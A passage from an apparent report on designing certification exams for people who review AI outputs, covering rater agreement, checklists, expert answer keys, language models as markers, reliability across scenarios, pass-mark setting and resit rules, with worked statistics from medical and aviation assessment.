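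Averaging marks from several instructors makes the result much more reliable. By the standard formula for combining raters, the average of seven marks would have a reliability of about 0.91. The NATS exam has one instructor for each run, but it has three runs and an assessor who reads all the reports. That should be more reliable than a single mark, but the agreement test covered only the instructors' scores, so two assessors might still reach different verdicts from the same three reports. A body that copies this scheme should first test whether assessors agree, because the assessor decides who passes.

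### Agreement when nearly everyone passes

Certification bodies often report the percentage of candidates on whom two examiners agree. This figure is easy to understand but almost useless when few candidates fail, because two examiners who each fail 5% of candidates at random will agree on about 90% of them.

*DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when AI agents should ask before acting, contains a real example. Two reviewers judged whether 200 actions by AI agents were correct. They agreed on 95.5%. The reported totals are enough to reconstruct the whole table:

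| | Reviewer 2: correct | Reviewer 2: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: correct | 191 | 6 | 197 |
| Reviewer 1: uncertain | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 192 | 8 | 200 |

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Reviewer 1 marked 98.5% of the actions correct and Reviewer 2 marked 96%. If they had assigned those verdicts at random, both would have said "correct" for 0.985 × 0.96, or 94.6%, of the actions. The reviewers agreed 0.9 percentage points more often than chance, out of a possible 5.4, so kappa, the ratio of the two, is only 0.17.

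If the 200 actions were candidates for a certificate, at least one of the two examiners would doubt nine of them, and both would doubt only two. The examiners would agree on the other 191 candidates but disagree on seven of the nine whose result was in question.

Kappa here counts it as a disagreement when one reviewer chose "uncertain" and the other "incorrect". If both ratings count as doubts, kappa doubles to 0.35. Even then, it couldn't have exceeded about 0.54, because one reviewer raised three doubts and the other eight. A certification body would do better to publish the table than either summary figure.

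Kappa was low because the reviewers had different ideas of what "correct" meant when an agent did something safer than the expected action, and the paper does not treat correctness as a validated measure. On whether the actions were safe, the same two people agreed 98.5% of the time, only three points more than on correctness, but kappa was 0.79. An exam for operators will raise the same question when a candidate puts a harmless case on hold out of caution. The complaint exam counts that as a false alarm, and two raters can apply this rule in the same way whether or not they agree with it.

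### Checklists and global ratings

Medical educators have argued for decades about two kinds of scoring form, the checklist and the global rating. A *checklist* names observable actions, and the rater ticks each one the candidate does. With a *global rating*, the rater judges quality on a scale, like the four levels at NATS. *A review of instruments for assessing complex vocational competence* points out that every task needs its own checklist, although checklists look more objective.

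Raters agree about as well with checklists as with global ratings. In 45 studies of simulated care up to early 2013 that used both forms, agreement between raters was 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The two scores had a pooled correlation of 0.76. Global ratings were more consistent across the items on a form (0.92 against 0.66) and across stations (0.80 against 0.69). Their consistency across items may be partly misleading, because a rater who likes a candidate may raise every mark on the form, which makes the items agree without measuring anything more.

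Some checklists perform much worse than these averages. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, 12 raters assessed 144 doctors at the end of a two-week course, and eight raters later re-marked 22 of them on video. Rater agreement on the checklist was 0.30 for whether an action was correct and 0.39 for whether it was timely. The checklist score barely correlated with the global rating (0.19) and had no significant correlation with a knowledge test. The global rating correlated somewhat better with the knowledge test, but still weakly (0.27).

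Other checklists worked well. *The Process of Developing an Assessment Checklist for Simulated Infant Respiratory Distress* describes a 19-item checklist that experts agreed on over several rounds of consultation, with a kappa of 0.82. *Bronchiolitis Simulation Module in the Pediatric Preclerkship Educational Exercises (PRECEDE) Curriculum* used a 19-item checklist built by the same method. Fourteen of its items involved timed responses. Each item had a description and three possible marks: not done, done partially or incorrectly, and done correctly and completely. Raters needed little or no training.

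Part of the difference probably comes from how much each item leaves to the rater's judgment. Two people who watch the same video can disagree about whether a doctor acted "in time" if the form gives no limit. An exam for AI operators has an advantage over medicine here because the software can record when the candidate put the charger case on hold, so no rater has to judge whether minute 51 was timely.

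A high agreement figure can also come from items that are too simple to be worth much. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* reports agreement of 0.99 for a checklist of steps such as putting on gloves. The researchers dropped both glove items because every participant completed them. Dropping such items makes sense when the aim is to tell people apart, but not when it is to license them. An examiner should keep an item such as finding the stop button even if every candidate so far has managed it, because a later candidate who can't find it should not pass.

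The more serious complaint about checklists is that they reward thoroughness. *Skill Proficiency is Predicted by Intubation Frequency of Emergency Medicine Attending Physicians* mentions that a novice can perform every step badly and get the same score as an expert. The researchers therefore added a scale for qualities such as coordination and timing. An operator can likewise complete every step on a checklist by opening each complaint and photo for two seconds. The log will show that she opened them all, though she may not have examined any of them.

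*Behavioural anchors* are a compromise between the two forms. The rater picks a level on a scale, but the form describes the behaviour that belongs to each level. "Mostly achieved with minor errors" is a weak anchor because raters must decide for themselves what is minor. The complaint exam's rubric has stronger anchors, which base the marks for a note on what it names. A rater can still misread a note, but has less room to reward a candidate for sounding confident. These anchors are specific to the charger, so someone has to write new ones for every case, a drawback they share with checklists.

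### Keys made from experts' answers

The charger case has a right answer because the company has a rule on heat damage, but a borderline shadow on a mammogram may not have one when it is read. The usual solution is to ask a panel of experts and adopt the majority's answer, but this marks a candidate wrong for agreeing with a respectable minority of the panel.

The *script concordance test*, from medical education, gives partial credit for answers that only a minority of experts chose. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) presents it as a way to test how people interpret data in ambiguous situations. Each item describes a case and a proposed course of action, then adds one new piece of information. The candidate marks on a scale from −2 to +2 how strongly the information counts against or supports that action. A panel of experts answers the same items beforehand.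 The panel's most popular answer earns full credit, and the others earn credit in proportion to how many experts chose them.

Suppose a tool grades a faint shadow as probably harmless, and a radiologist is inclined to accept this. The new information is that the patient's sister had breast cancer at 41. Ten invented experts answer as follows:

| Effect on the case for accepting the grade | Experts | Credit |
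|---|---|---|
| −2, much weaker | 2 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| −1, somewhat weaker | 5 | 5/5 = 1 |
| 0, no effect | 3 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| +1, somewhat stronger | 0 | 0 |
| +2, much stronger | 0 | 0 |

Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2013), in *Script Concordance Testing*, defend this scoring by arguing that experts differ in ill-defined situations, so a test of such situations should take those differences into account. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist exams in German-speaking countries, cites some evidence that the scores are meaningful. In earlier work, they rose with training and predicted how candidates later reasoned in oral exams.

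Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, nevertheless concluded that nobody should recommend this kind of scoring. They found logical inconsistencies in the keys. These can arise when a panel splits between −1 and +1, because the key then gives credit both for saying that the information weakens the case and for saying that it strengthens it, although at most one of those answers can be right.

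Their second objection is that studies of the test's reliability had mostly examined whether the items give consistent results, and had generally ignored whether a different panel would produce a different key or whether candidates would score the same on another day.

The third problem is the most damaging. Answers near the middle of the scale score higher on average than answers at the ends, so cautious candidates gain marks regardless of what they know. Lineberry and colleagues re-analysed one set of real results and found that a candidate who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of those who used the scale as intended. In the invented item, 0 scores 0.6, while a radiologist who takes the family history very seriously gets 0.4. An exam that rewards operators for noncommittal answers would teach them the wrong habit.

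Lineberry and colleagues suggested a three-point scale, which asks only about the direction of the effect. This would remove the penalty for strong answers, but scores would still depend on who sits on the panel. Defenders of the method have also taken gaming seriously. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) investigated it in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* because of growing concern about how candidates arrive at their answers.

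*Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* measured how much scores depend on who supplies the answer key. In France, 985 students took a 30-item test, which the researchers marked with keys from three groups: doctors still in training, less experienced physicians and experienced physicians. With 20 panellists in each group, the median scores were 69.1, 67.1 and 65.4 respectively. With ten, they were 68.4, 67.7 and 62.5, so a pass mark of 65 would have failed the median student under the experienced physicians' key but not under the other two, for the same set of answers. Cutting the experienced panel from 20 to ten lowered the median by almost three points.

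The French panels at least consisted of undisputed experts. Many AI systems have no such group, because the system has been in use for only a year and the most experienced operators are those who have accepted its outputs most often. If they all overlook the same error, the answer key will include it, and a candidate who notices it will lose marks. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, states that scores of this kind reflect agreement with expert opinion, not with an external standard. Panels for an operator exam should therefore see the underlying evidence before they see the AI's recommendation.

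An answer key can also be based on outcomes. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark of choices between two options in long tasks, people reviewed 100 of the questions. After they had seen the outcome, 170 of their 172 judgements with a clear preference supported the benchmark's label. That is far more agreement than panels usually reach, but the reviewers knew the outcome and a candidate does not. A biopsy may show that a shadow was cancer without showing that a careful radiologist should have recalled the patient on the evidence available at the time. Outcomes are best used to catch a panel's shared mistakes, and someone still has to check that the cue was present in the evidence the candidate saw.

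### Right answers without the situation

A *situational judgement test* describes a situation at work and offers several responses, usually in writing. It is much cheaper than a simulator, so an employer who can't afford staged sessions may use one instead. In *How “Situational” Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?*, Krumm, Lievens and colleagues removed the situation descriptions to test whether candidates need them.

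In the first study, 436 students and working people took a commercial teamwork test of 35 questions with four options each. Those who saw the full questions, including the situation, averaged 20.6 correct answers, while those who saw only the options averaged 17.7, about twice what guessing would produce. Leaving out the situation made no statistically significant difference for 25 of the 35 questions (71%) after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, the figure was 46%.

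The second study is closer to an operator's work. In it, 552 pilots answered ten questions on pilot judgement, ten on teamwork and ten on integrity. The researchers expected the situation to matter more for flying, where the right decision depends on weather, position and fuel. But six of the ten flying questions showed no significant difference after the correction, and three showed none even before it. On the flying questions, 190 people who had never been pilots averaged 5.3 out of 10, compared with 6.1 for the pilots.

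The situation may have mattered even where no difference was found, since a strict test can miss a small effect, and people did score about three points lower on average without it. But the options also reveal a lot. In one sample question about an electrical failure at night, three of the four options state how far away the proposed airport is. In a third study, 40 people thought aloud. Without the situation, they mostly compared the options with one another or picked what is generally good for a team. The situation mattered most when a question required job knowledge and its options described actions specific to the circumstances.

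Rockstuhl (2015) proposes asking candidates how they interpret the situation as well as what they would do. In an operator exam, this would reward a candidate who works out that the summary left out the brown plug. But the question, like other requests for explanations, can alert the candidate that something is wrong.

Removing the situation is also an easy way to try out new items. The examiner can show some experienced reviewers the agent's summary and proposed priority for case 23 without the complaint or the photo. If most of them raise the priority anyway, because any mention of a warm charger makes them nervous, the item tests general caution rather than whether a candidate checks. The Tasteful Agent uses a filter of this kind. In one group of questions that it kept, judges given only the two options agreed with each other 51.7% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, so the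 options alone evidently did not give the answer away.

### How closely experts match an expert key

A panel can produce an answer key for almost anything, but an equally good expert might still score poorly on it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this for evaluating AI safety research proposals, a task with no agreed answer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

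Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, but across all preferences, agreement with researchers outside the discussion fell from 53% to 49%. Two examiners who talk may converge on each other's view, so a body that trains its raters through discussion should check them against raters who took no part in it.

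Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs where a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other experienced researchers match the answer key 77% of the time. A more common calculation gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

So even after the designers had thrown out the closest calls, an expert would disagree with the key on roughly one question in four or five. If an exam had 20 such questions and a pass mark of 16, an expert who matches the key on 77% of questions would pass only about half the time, and one who matches it on 83% would pass about three times in four. The examiner could lower the pass mark, but then weaker candidates would pass too.

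The researchers' recorded discussions show which disagreements an examiner could remove. About 37% came from misreadings, confusing text, ambiguity about the question or ignorance of earlier work. Better writing and more time would fix many of these. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, which matches the published schedule. Editing cannot settle another 44%, which came from different expectations about what would work or from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently.

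An examiner can drop every item on which experts disagree, but the exam then doesn't test the judgement that may be the hardest part of the job. For operators, it seems better to keep a few of these items and penalise only the errors that all the experts would reject. For example, two radiologists may reasonably differ over whether to recall a patient with a borderline shadow, but neither should accept the tool's grade without looking at the previous scan.

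### Language models as markers

Human raters are expensive, and a language model could read a thousand candidates' notes overnight. TASTE provides some indirect evidence of how well a model would mark them, though the models it tested judged another AI's proposals rather than people's work. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the answer key 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance.

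Some of the models' errors would matter in an exam. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted the probability that a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, contrary to the rubric they were given. In an exam, such a model might favour the candidate who restates the question neatly over the one who noticed the plug.

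Most of the models did better when given the researchers' rubric. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences helped only some of them. With examples, the models often used shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. If a certification body shows a model previously marked scripts, the model could end up copying one examiner's tastes.

Checking whether a note mentions heat damage and says where the complaint describes it is much easier than judging research, and a current model would probably do it well. The certification body should still test the model on notes that several people have marked, including some that are well written but wrong. It should also compare how often the model agrees with the human raters to how often they agree with each other. A model that matches one rater 80% of the time is doing badly if two raters match each other 95% of the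 time, but quite well if they match only 82% of the time.

The National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA) in the United States has rules on AI for bodies that want its accreditation. NCCA's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Certification Programs* (April 2025) allows AI to produce preliminary scores if the body has validated the AI's role and discloses it to the public. A model may suggest changes to a pass mark, but it must not replace the judgement of qualified people in setting one or decide on its own who gets a certificate. The commission can base accreditation decisions on this guidance.

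How much a person must check is less clear. The section on awarding certificates requires qualified staff to review, audit and approve any AI output that contributes to a decision. The section on scoring calls for systematic reviews of the process but says that nobody has to review every score individually. A person must lead a review of any decision against a candidate before it becomes final, while periodic sampling is enough for favourable decisions. This protects candidates from an unfair fail, which is reasonable for most professions. But when the candidate will be the last check on an AI system, a mistaken pass is more dangerous than a mistaken fail, and a person is less likely to review it.

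The guidance also lists what the human staff must be able to do, and the list is almost the same as the one in Article 14. An examiner who checks a model's marks is therefore an operator too, and is just as likely as any other operator to start approving them without reading. NCCA requires audits of AI-assisted decisions but does not mention testing the people who approve them. A certification body could test them by adding a few wrong marks to the model's and counting how many the staff catch.

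## Statistical studies: how many scenarios are needed and where to set the pass mark

Even if all raters agreed, a candidate's result would still depend on which scenarios she was given. Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, had 18 practising anaesthetists each manage two simulated emergencies, such as hidden bleeding during an operation or a toxic reaction to a local anaesthetic. Two trained raters scored every performance, and their scores correlated at 0.69 for behaviour such as teamwork and 0.57 for technical skill. But a doctor's scores in the two emergencies correlated at only 0.21 and 0.22, although all the doctors were fully certified and the scenarios covered crises any of them should be able to manage.

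### Case specificity

Researchers call this pattern *case specificity*. Success in one case only weakly predicts success in the next, even within the same field. According to *The assessment of professional competence* (van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues, 2010), researchers first noticed it in long written simulations of patients. This was surprising because people had thought of clinical reasoning as a stable trait, like intelligence. Later studies found it in practically every type of assessment, probably because people solve problems with specific knowledge, which transfers poorly. A reviewer who knows what a scorched plug means may still overlook an invented safety record.

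The remedy is to test more cases, which takes time. *Assessing professional competence* (Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005) collects reliability estimates for several kinds of medical exam, including the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates rotate through short stations, each with its own task.

| Type of exam | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
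| Written patient simulations | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Oral exam on patient cases | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| OSCE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Short observed encounters with real patients | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Each row comes from a single study with its own design, so small differences between rows mean little. The usual minimum is 0.80, and a licensing exam should aim higher. The oral exam does as well as the carefully standardised OSCE, despite its reputation for subjectivity. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth conclude that broad sampling matters more than standardisation.

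Many real exams have reliability coefficients below 0.8. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* puts most OSCE coefficients between 0.5 and 0.6, and mentions a surgical exam that needed 38 stations to get above 0.8.

The complaint exam covers cases quickly, but only the five with planted errors test whether a candidate can detect errors. Medical figures suggest that an 80-minute exam with five errors is too short, though we can't use them to determine how long an operator exam should be.

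### More scenarios or more raters

*Generalisability theory* divides the variation in scores among its sources, then predicts what would happen with more scenarios or more raters. Sinz and colleagues did this for the behaviour scores of ten doctors who all faced the same two emergencies:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.10 | 24% | Some doctors are better overall |
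| Doctor × scenario | 2.14 | 46% | Doctors rank differently in the two scenarios |
| Doctor × rater | 0.42 | 9% | Raters rank the doctors differently |
| Scenario × rater | 0.16 | 3% | A rater is stricter in one scenario |
| Everything else | 0.81 | 18% | Unexplained |

The exam is meant to measure only the first row. For ranking candidates, the reliability with *s* scenarios and *r* raters is

1.10 / (1.10 + 2.14/s + 0.42/r + 0.81/(s × r))

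With two scenarios and two raters, reliability is 0.43. Doubling the raters raises it to 0.46, while doubling the scenarios raises it to 0.57 with the same number of ratings. Adding scenarios reduces the largest source of error, which adding raters does not affect.

The contrast is even clearer in *A generalizability study of the medical judgment vignettes interview*, where two judges assessed 29 people on three short dilemmas. The judges hardly differed, and reliability was 0.70. On those figures, adding judges would raise reliability to 0.71 at most, but adding three dilemmas would raise it to 0.82.

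Raters can still limit an exam's reliability if the same ones mark every scenario. Among eight other doctors whom Sinz and colleagues tested, raters disagreed more about particular individuals. With the same two raters, reliability could never have passed 0.60, however many scenarios the doctors faced. Giving each scenario a different rater improves reliability. In the group of ten, one rater marking ten scenarios gives a reliability of 0.61, while ten raters marking one scenario each give 0.77. Sinz and colleagues conclude that an exam with two raters would need more than 20 scenarios to reach 0.7. However, groups of ten and eight are too small for precise estimates.

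These coefficients describe how well an exam ranks people. Judging people against a fixed pass mark is harder because the result also depends on how difficult the scenarios were. *Assessment architecture, scoring, and evidence of quality in objective structured clinical examinations* (Espada-Salgado, Ramirez-Mora and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 63 studies of dental exams. One of these studies estimated that an exam needed about 12 stations to rank students, but 17 to decide who passed.

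A low coefficient can also mean that the candidates are very similar. In *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory*, differences between students made up only 4.8% of the variation, perhaps because they had all just finished the same training. The same could happen with operators from one company's course, so an examiner should also estimate how often candidates are wrongly passed or failed.

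### Scores for separate competencies

Employers often select managers through *assessment centres*, where candidates complete several simulated work exercises and trained assessors rate competencies such as communication in each one. Ratings of different competencies in one exercise resemble each other more than ratings of the same competency in different exercises, even though a good communicator should score well on communication every time.

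*Assessment centers do not measure competencies* (Dewberry, 2024) reviews four studies that used generalisability theory. Their samples range from 199 applicants for retail and customer service jobs in New Zealand to 2,917 British police officers. General performance accounted for between a third and a half of the variation, performance in particular exercises for between a quarter and a third, and competencies for 1–2%. One of the four, *Everything that you have ever been told about assessment center ratings* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, 2016), put the competencies' share at 1.11% or less among 698 candidates.

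Dewberry wants employers to stop reporting competency scores. Some researchers still defend these scores, and the special journal issue that carried his article included a proposal to measure inclusive leadership as a competency. Critics also object that assessors often rate each competency on a single item, and that one item is too narrow to capture a competency. Dewberry replies that two of the four studies used several items per competency and still found almost nothing.

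If an examiner adds up each row of the complaint exam's rubric across cases, the three totals may mostly reflect the candidate's overall ability and which cases she got. Reporting one overall result would be safer until data from real candidates show that the totals measure different things. Catches and false alarms, both of which the software counts, should still be reported separately, because a nervous candidate can catch more simply by flagging more often, which also produces more false alarms.

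### How often the right candidates pass

An exam can pass someone below the required standard (a *wrong pass*) or fail someone who meets it (a *wrong fail*). The probability of each is easy to calculate for a simple version of the complaint exam, in which a candidate must catch at least four of the five planted errors to pass.

An operator who catches 90% of errors in the long run catches all five with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. She catches exactly four with a probability of 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 33%. Together that makes 92%. The same calculation for other operators and for a longer exam gives:

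| Rule | Catches 90% | Catches 80% | Catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of 5 errors | 92% pass | 74% pass | 53% pass |
| At least 16 of 20 errors | 96% pass | 63% pass | 24% pass |

More than half of the people who catch only 70% of errors pass the short exam. Suppose that 90 of 100 candidates catch 90% of errors and the other ten catch 70%. About five of the weak candidates pass and five fail. About seven of the good candidates also fail, so most of those who fail are competent. In an exam with 20 errors to catch, about two weak candidates pass and four good ones fail.

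The longer exam would take 5 hours and 20 minutes at the planned pace, because 20 errors require 160 cases if one output in eight is still wrong. Planting all 20 errors among 40 cases would save time, but a candidate who finds that half the outputs are wrong will stop trusting any of them.

These figures assume that an operator has the same chance of catching every error, and that catching or missing one doesn't change her chance of catching the next. The second assumption fails if, for example, she has good and bad days. An operator who catches 90% of errors on good days and 50% on bad ones averages 70%, but she passes the 20-error exam 48% of the time instead of 24%. One who alternates between 100% and 80% averages 90%, but passes only 81% of the time instead of 96%. Splitting the exam over several days would reduce this effect.

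Independence also fails if the errors are too similar. If all 20 are visible only in photos, and a candidate either always opens photos or never does, the exam in effect has one error. It would pass 90% of the good operators and 70% of the weak ones. The examiner has to vary the errors to get the benefit of having 20.

A rule about catches alone would also pass someone who puts every case on hold, so the complaint exam allows no more than three false alarms on the 35 correct outputs. A candidate who wrongly stops 2% of correct outputs will almost always stay within this limit. At 6%, the rate among Yan's untrained approvers, the chance of staying within it is 84%. It falls to about half for a candidate who wrongly stops 10%, and to only 6% for one who wrongly stops 20%. If catches and false alarms are independent, someone who catches 90% of errors but wrongly stops 6% of correct outputs passes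 both parts 78% of the time. The longer exam, which allows 12 false alarms on 140 correct outputs, is fairer to the 6% candidate and stricter on the 10% candidate. Their chances of staying within its limit are 92% and about a third.

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) distinguishes between prescriptive rules, which a vehicle must never break, and risk-based rules, which limit how often something bad may happen. A single test can show that a vehicle broke a prescriptive rule, such as the rule against causing a collision when everyone else drives reasonably. A risk-based rule requires many tests, and even then the result may be unclear. In the paper's example, the limit is one severe outcome in 10 million tests. Having no severe outcomes in 10 million tests wouldn't prove that a vehicle meets the limit, because a vehicle exactly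 at the limit would have none 37% of the time. Having two wouldn't prove that it exceeds the limit either.

Exams for people face the same problem on a smaller scale. An operator who catches only 55% of errors has a 5% chance of catching all five in a five-error exam, so a perfect score is weak evidence of excellence. To show at the usual 5% significance level that an operator catches more than 90% of errors, an examiner would need 29 errors without a miss. Yet missing two of five doesn't prove incompetence, since an operator who catches 90% will do that badly or worse 8% of the time. The examining body has to decide whether to require proof of competence or to fail only candidates it can show are incompetent. When an operator is the last check on a dangerous system, candidates should have to prove they are competent.

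### Three ways to set a pass mark

So far the rule of four in five has been an assumption. *Standard setting* cites Kane's distinction between the standard, a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable ability, and the passing score, a point on a particular test. The methods below turn a judgement about the standard into a passing score.

In the *Angoff method*, a panel of experts sets the pass mark by judging the test items. The experts first agree on what a barely competent candidate is like. Each then estimates, for every item, the probability that such a candidate would get it right. The examiner averages the estimates for each item and adds up the averages. If the averages for the five planted errors are 0.95, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.65, the total is 4.0, and the pass mark is four. In modified versions, the experts discuss their estimates and look at real results before settling on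 a figure.

The method can be used before anyone has taken the exam, so it suits a new certificate. Its weakness is that the experts on the panel know where the errors are, and an error looks obvious once someone has pointed it out. Few experts would have predicted how rarely Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command. Panel members should therefore take the exam before they see the answer key.

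*Borderline regression* sets the pass mark from candidates' results. At each station, an examiner scores the candidate on a checklist and separately gives an overall rating, such as clear fail, borderline or clear pass. After the exam, a statistician fits a straight line that predicts checklist scores from overall ratings. The predicted score for a borderline rating becomes the station's pass mark. In *Evaluating the validity evidence of an OSCE*, this method gave one station a pass mark of 72. The simpler *borderline group* method uses the average checklist score of the candidates whom examiners rated borderline as the pass mark.

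Regression needs many candidates. South African postgraduate exams often have too few and use a modified Angoff method instead, according to *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training*. An operator exam would also need someone to watch each session, live or in replay, and rate it without seeing the score.

In the *contrasting groups* method, judges who haven't seen the exam scores sort people of known competence into a competent and a not yet competent group. Both groups take the exam, and the examiner plots their scores and sets the pass mark where the two curves cross. For example, if one group catches 90% of 20 errors and the other 70%, the curves cross between 16 and 17. A pass mark of 17 would pass 87% of the first group and 11% of the second, compared with 96% and 24% at 16. If wrong passes are much worse than wrong fails, the examiner can raise the mark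 to 18, which would pass 68% and 4%.

This is the most direct of the three methods, but it will be hard to use for AI operators. A supervisor can see which reviewers are fast but may never learn which ones miss errors, because errors that nobody notices go unreported.

The methods don't always give the same pass mark. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* compared three of them on one exam. For senior residents, the Angoff method gave an overall pass mark of 57%, and both borderline methods gave 53%. The difference was not statistically significant, although four points can decide whether an individual passes. For junior residents, the Angoff mark was significantly lower than the others at every station. Because the experts' estimates in the Angoff method gave a higher mark than the borderline methods for seniors and a lower one for juniors, an examiner can't simply correct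 for a known bias.

The two borderline methods tend to agree, as *Comparing the cut score for the borderline group method* found with 107 Korean students, but this is less reassuring because both use the same examiners' ratings. For the contrasting groups method, *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* cites one study in which the pass mark differed from the Angoff mark and another in which it didn't. It also quotes the measurement specialist Robert Brennan, who saw little reason to expect different methods to agree.

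The method used to set the pass mark can change the result for many candidates. In *Competency-based Standard Setting for a High-stakes Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, new pass marks from a modified Angoff procedure substantially reduced the failure rate. An operator certificate should state which method produced its pass mark. If using two methods is practical, the difference between their pass marks roughly indicates how arbitrary the mark is.

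### Averages, minimums and critical tasks

An exam with several parts also needs a rule for combining the results. Under an averaging rule, strength in one part makes up for weakness in another. A minimums rule requires a certain level in every part, as the NRC does for its competencies. Under a critical-task rule, anyone who misses one particular action fails.

Suppose the 20 errors in the longer complaint exam consist of five hazards, five wrong departments, five invented facts and five missing facts. The table shows how often three hypothetical operators would pass, again assuming independence. The third is excellent at catching every type of error except invented facts, of which she catches only 40%.

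| Rule | Catches 90% of every kind | Catches 70% of every kind | Catches 95% of three kinds, 40% of the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 16 of 20 overall | 96% | 24% | 72% |
| At least 4 of 5 of every kind | 71% | 8% | 8% |
| At least 16 overall, including the charger case | 87% | 20% | 69% |
| At least 16 overall and at least 3 of 5 of every kind | 94% | 22% | 31% |

Averaging passes most good operators, but it usually also passes the operator with the dangerous gap. Strict minimums stop that operator but also fail 29% of good ones, because each of the four decisions is based on only five errors. Combining a low minimum with an overall mark seems the best compromise here. Compared with averaging, it more than halves the wrong passes for the operator with the gap and lowers the good operator's pass rate by two percentage points.

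The critical-task rule lowers the pass rate of good operators by nine percentage points and that of weak ones by only four, because a good operator who misses one error in ten will sometimes miss the critical one. The rule works much better if competent people almost never get the critical task wrong. In the original exam, a candidate must catch the charger case and three of the other four errors. Someone who catches each error 90% of the time passes that part 85% of the time. If she catches the charger case 99% of the time and the others 90%, she passes 94% of the time. Before making a task critical, an examiner should therefore try it on experienced operators. If one in ten misses it, either the case is too obscure or the operators need training before being tested.

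Medical exams use all of these rules. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a Nigerian course on fitting contraceptive devices in which trainees had to get 80% of the ordinary steps and every critical step right. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* tested 13 surgical trainees at eight stations. Nine passed on their average score, nine passed when they also had to pass half the stations, and only one passed all eight stations.

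*Documenting clinical performance problems among medical students* describes an exam at Michigan State University in which students had to pass at least four of six cases. To pass a case, a student had to show minimum competence in communication, history-taking and physical examination. A student with a 95% chance of meeting each minimum would pass 86% of cases and 96% of exams. If she had to pass all six cases, she would pass only 40% of exams.

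Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, estimated how often an exam at Heidelberg wrongly passed or failed students. The exam had two written parts and an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), each with a reliability above 0.75, and students had to pass all three. About a third of the students below standard in a given part would pass it anyway. Requiring all three parts reduced wrong passes to 17% of the students below standard in at least one part. Wrong fails rose to 3.5% of the students who met the standard, from at most 2% on any single part. Because so few students were below standard, only 36% of those who failed were actually below it.

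### Resits

Resits reverse this pattern. At Heidelberg, students could repeat each part twice. The figures below are estimates per 1,000 students, on the assumption that nobody learns anything between attempts:

| Heidelberg rule | Wrong passes | Correct fails | Wrong fails | Correct passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt at all three parts | 4 | 19 | 34 | 943 |
| Up to two resits in each part | 12 | 11 | 2 | 975 |

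With retakes, almost all students who meet the standard eventually pass, but so do more than half of those below it. This assumes that students don't improve between attempts, which is pessimistic because most people study after failing. The assumption is reasonable for a candidate who retakes the exam without studying. Retakes weaken the short complaint exam even more. With three attempts, an operator who catches 70% of errors passes under the four-in-five rule 90% of the time. If the exam has 20 errors instead of five, she passes 56% of the time.

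An examining body could require training before a resit. The Nigerian course offered training to those who failed a station. The examining body could also make the second exam more informative than the first. Möltner and colleagues suggest setting a high pass mark on the first exam, so that hardly anyone below standard passes, and giving everyone else a second exam with questions chosen to separate borderline candidates. For the complaint exam, a first pass mark of 18 out of 20 would let most good operators finish early and leave more time to test the rest.

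### Different scenarios for different candidates

A resit or a second day of exams needs new cases, which may be harder than the original ones. In Sinz and colleagues' study, the eight doctors in the second group averaged 5.9 out of 9 for behaviour in the bleeding scenario and 3.2 in the toxic reaction scenario. If each doctor had faced only one of the two, the choice of scenario would have affected their scores more than most differences in skill.

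The same thing can happen with planted errors. Suppose an operator catches 95% of the errors in an easy set and 85% in a hard one. If she must catch at least four out of five to pass, she passes the easy exam 98% of the time and the hard one 84% of the time. With 20 errors and a pass mark of 16, her chances are over 99% if all the errors come from the easy set and 83% if they all come from the hard one. A longer exam therefore helps only if each exam mixes easy and hard errors.

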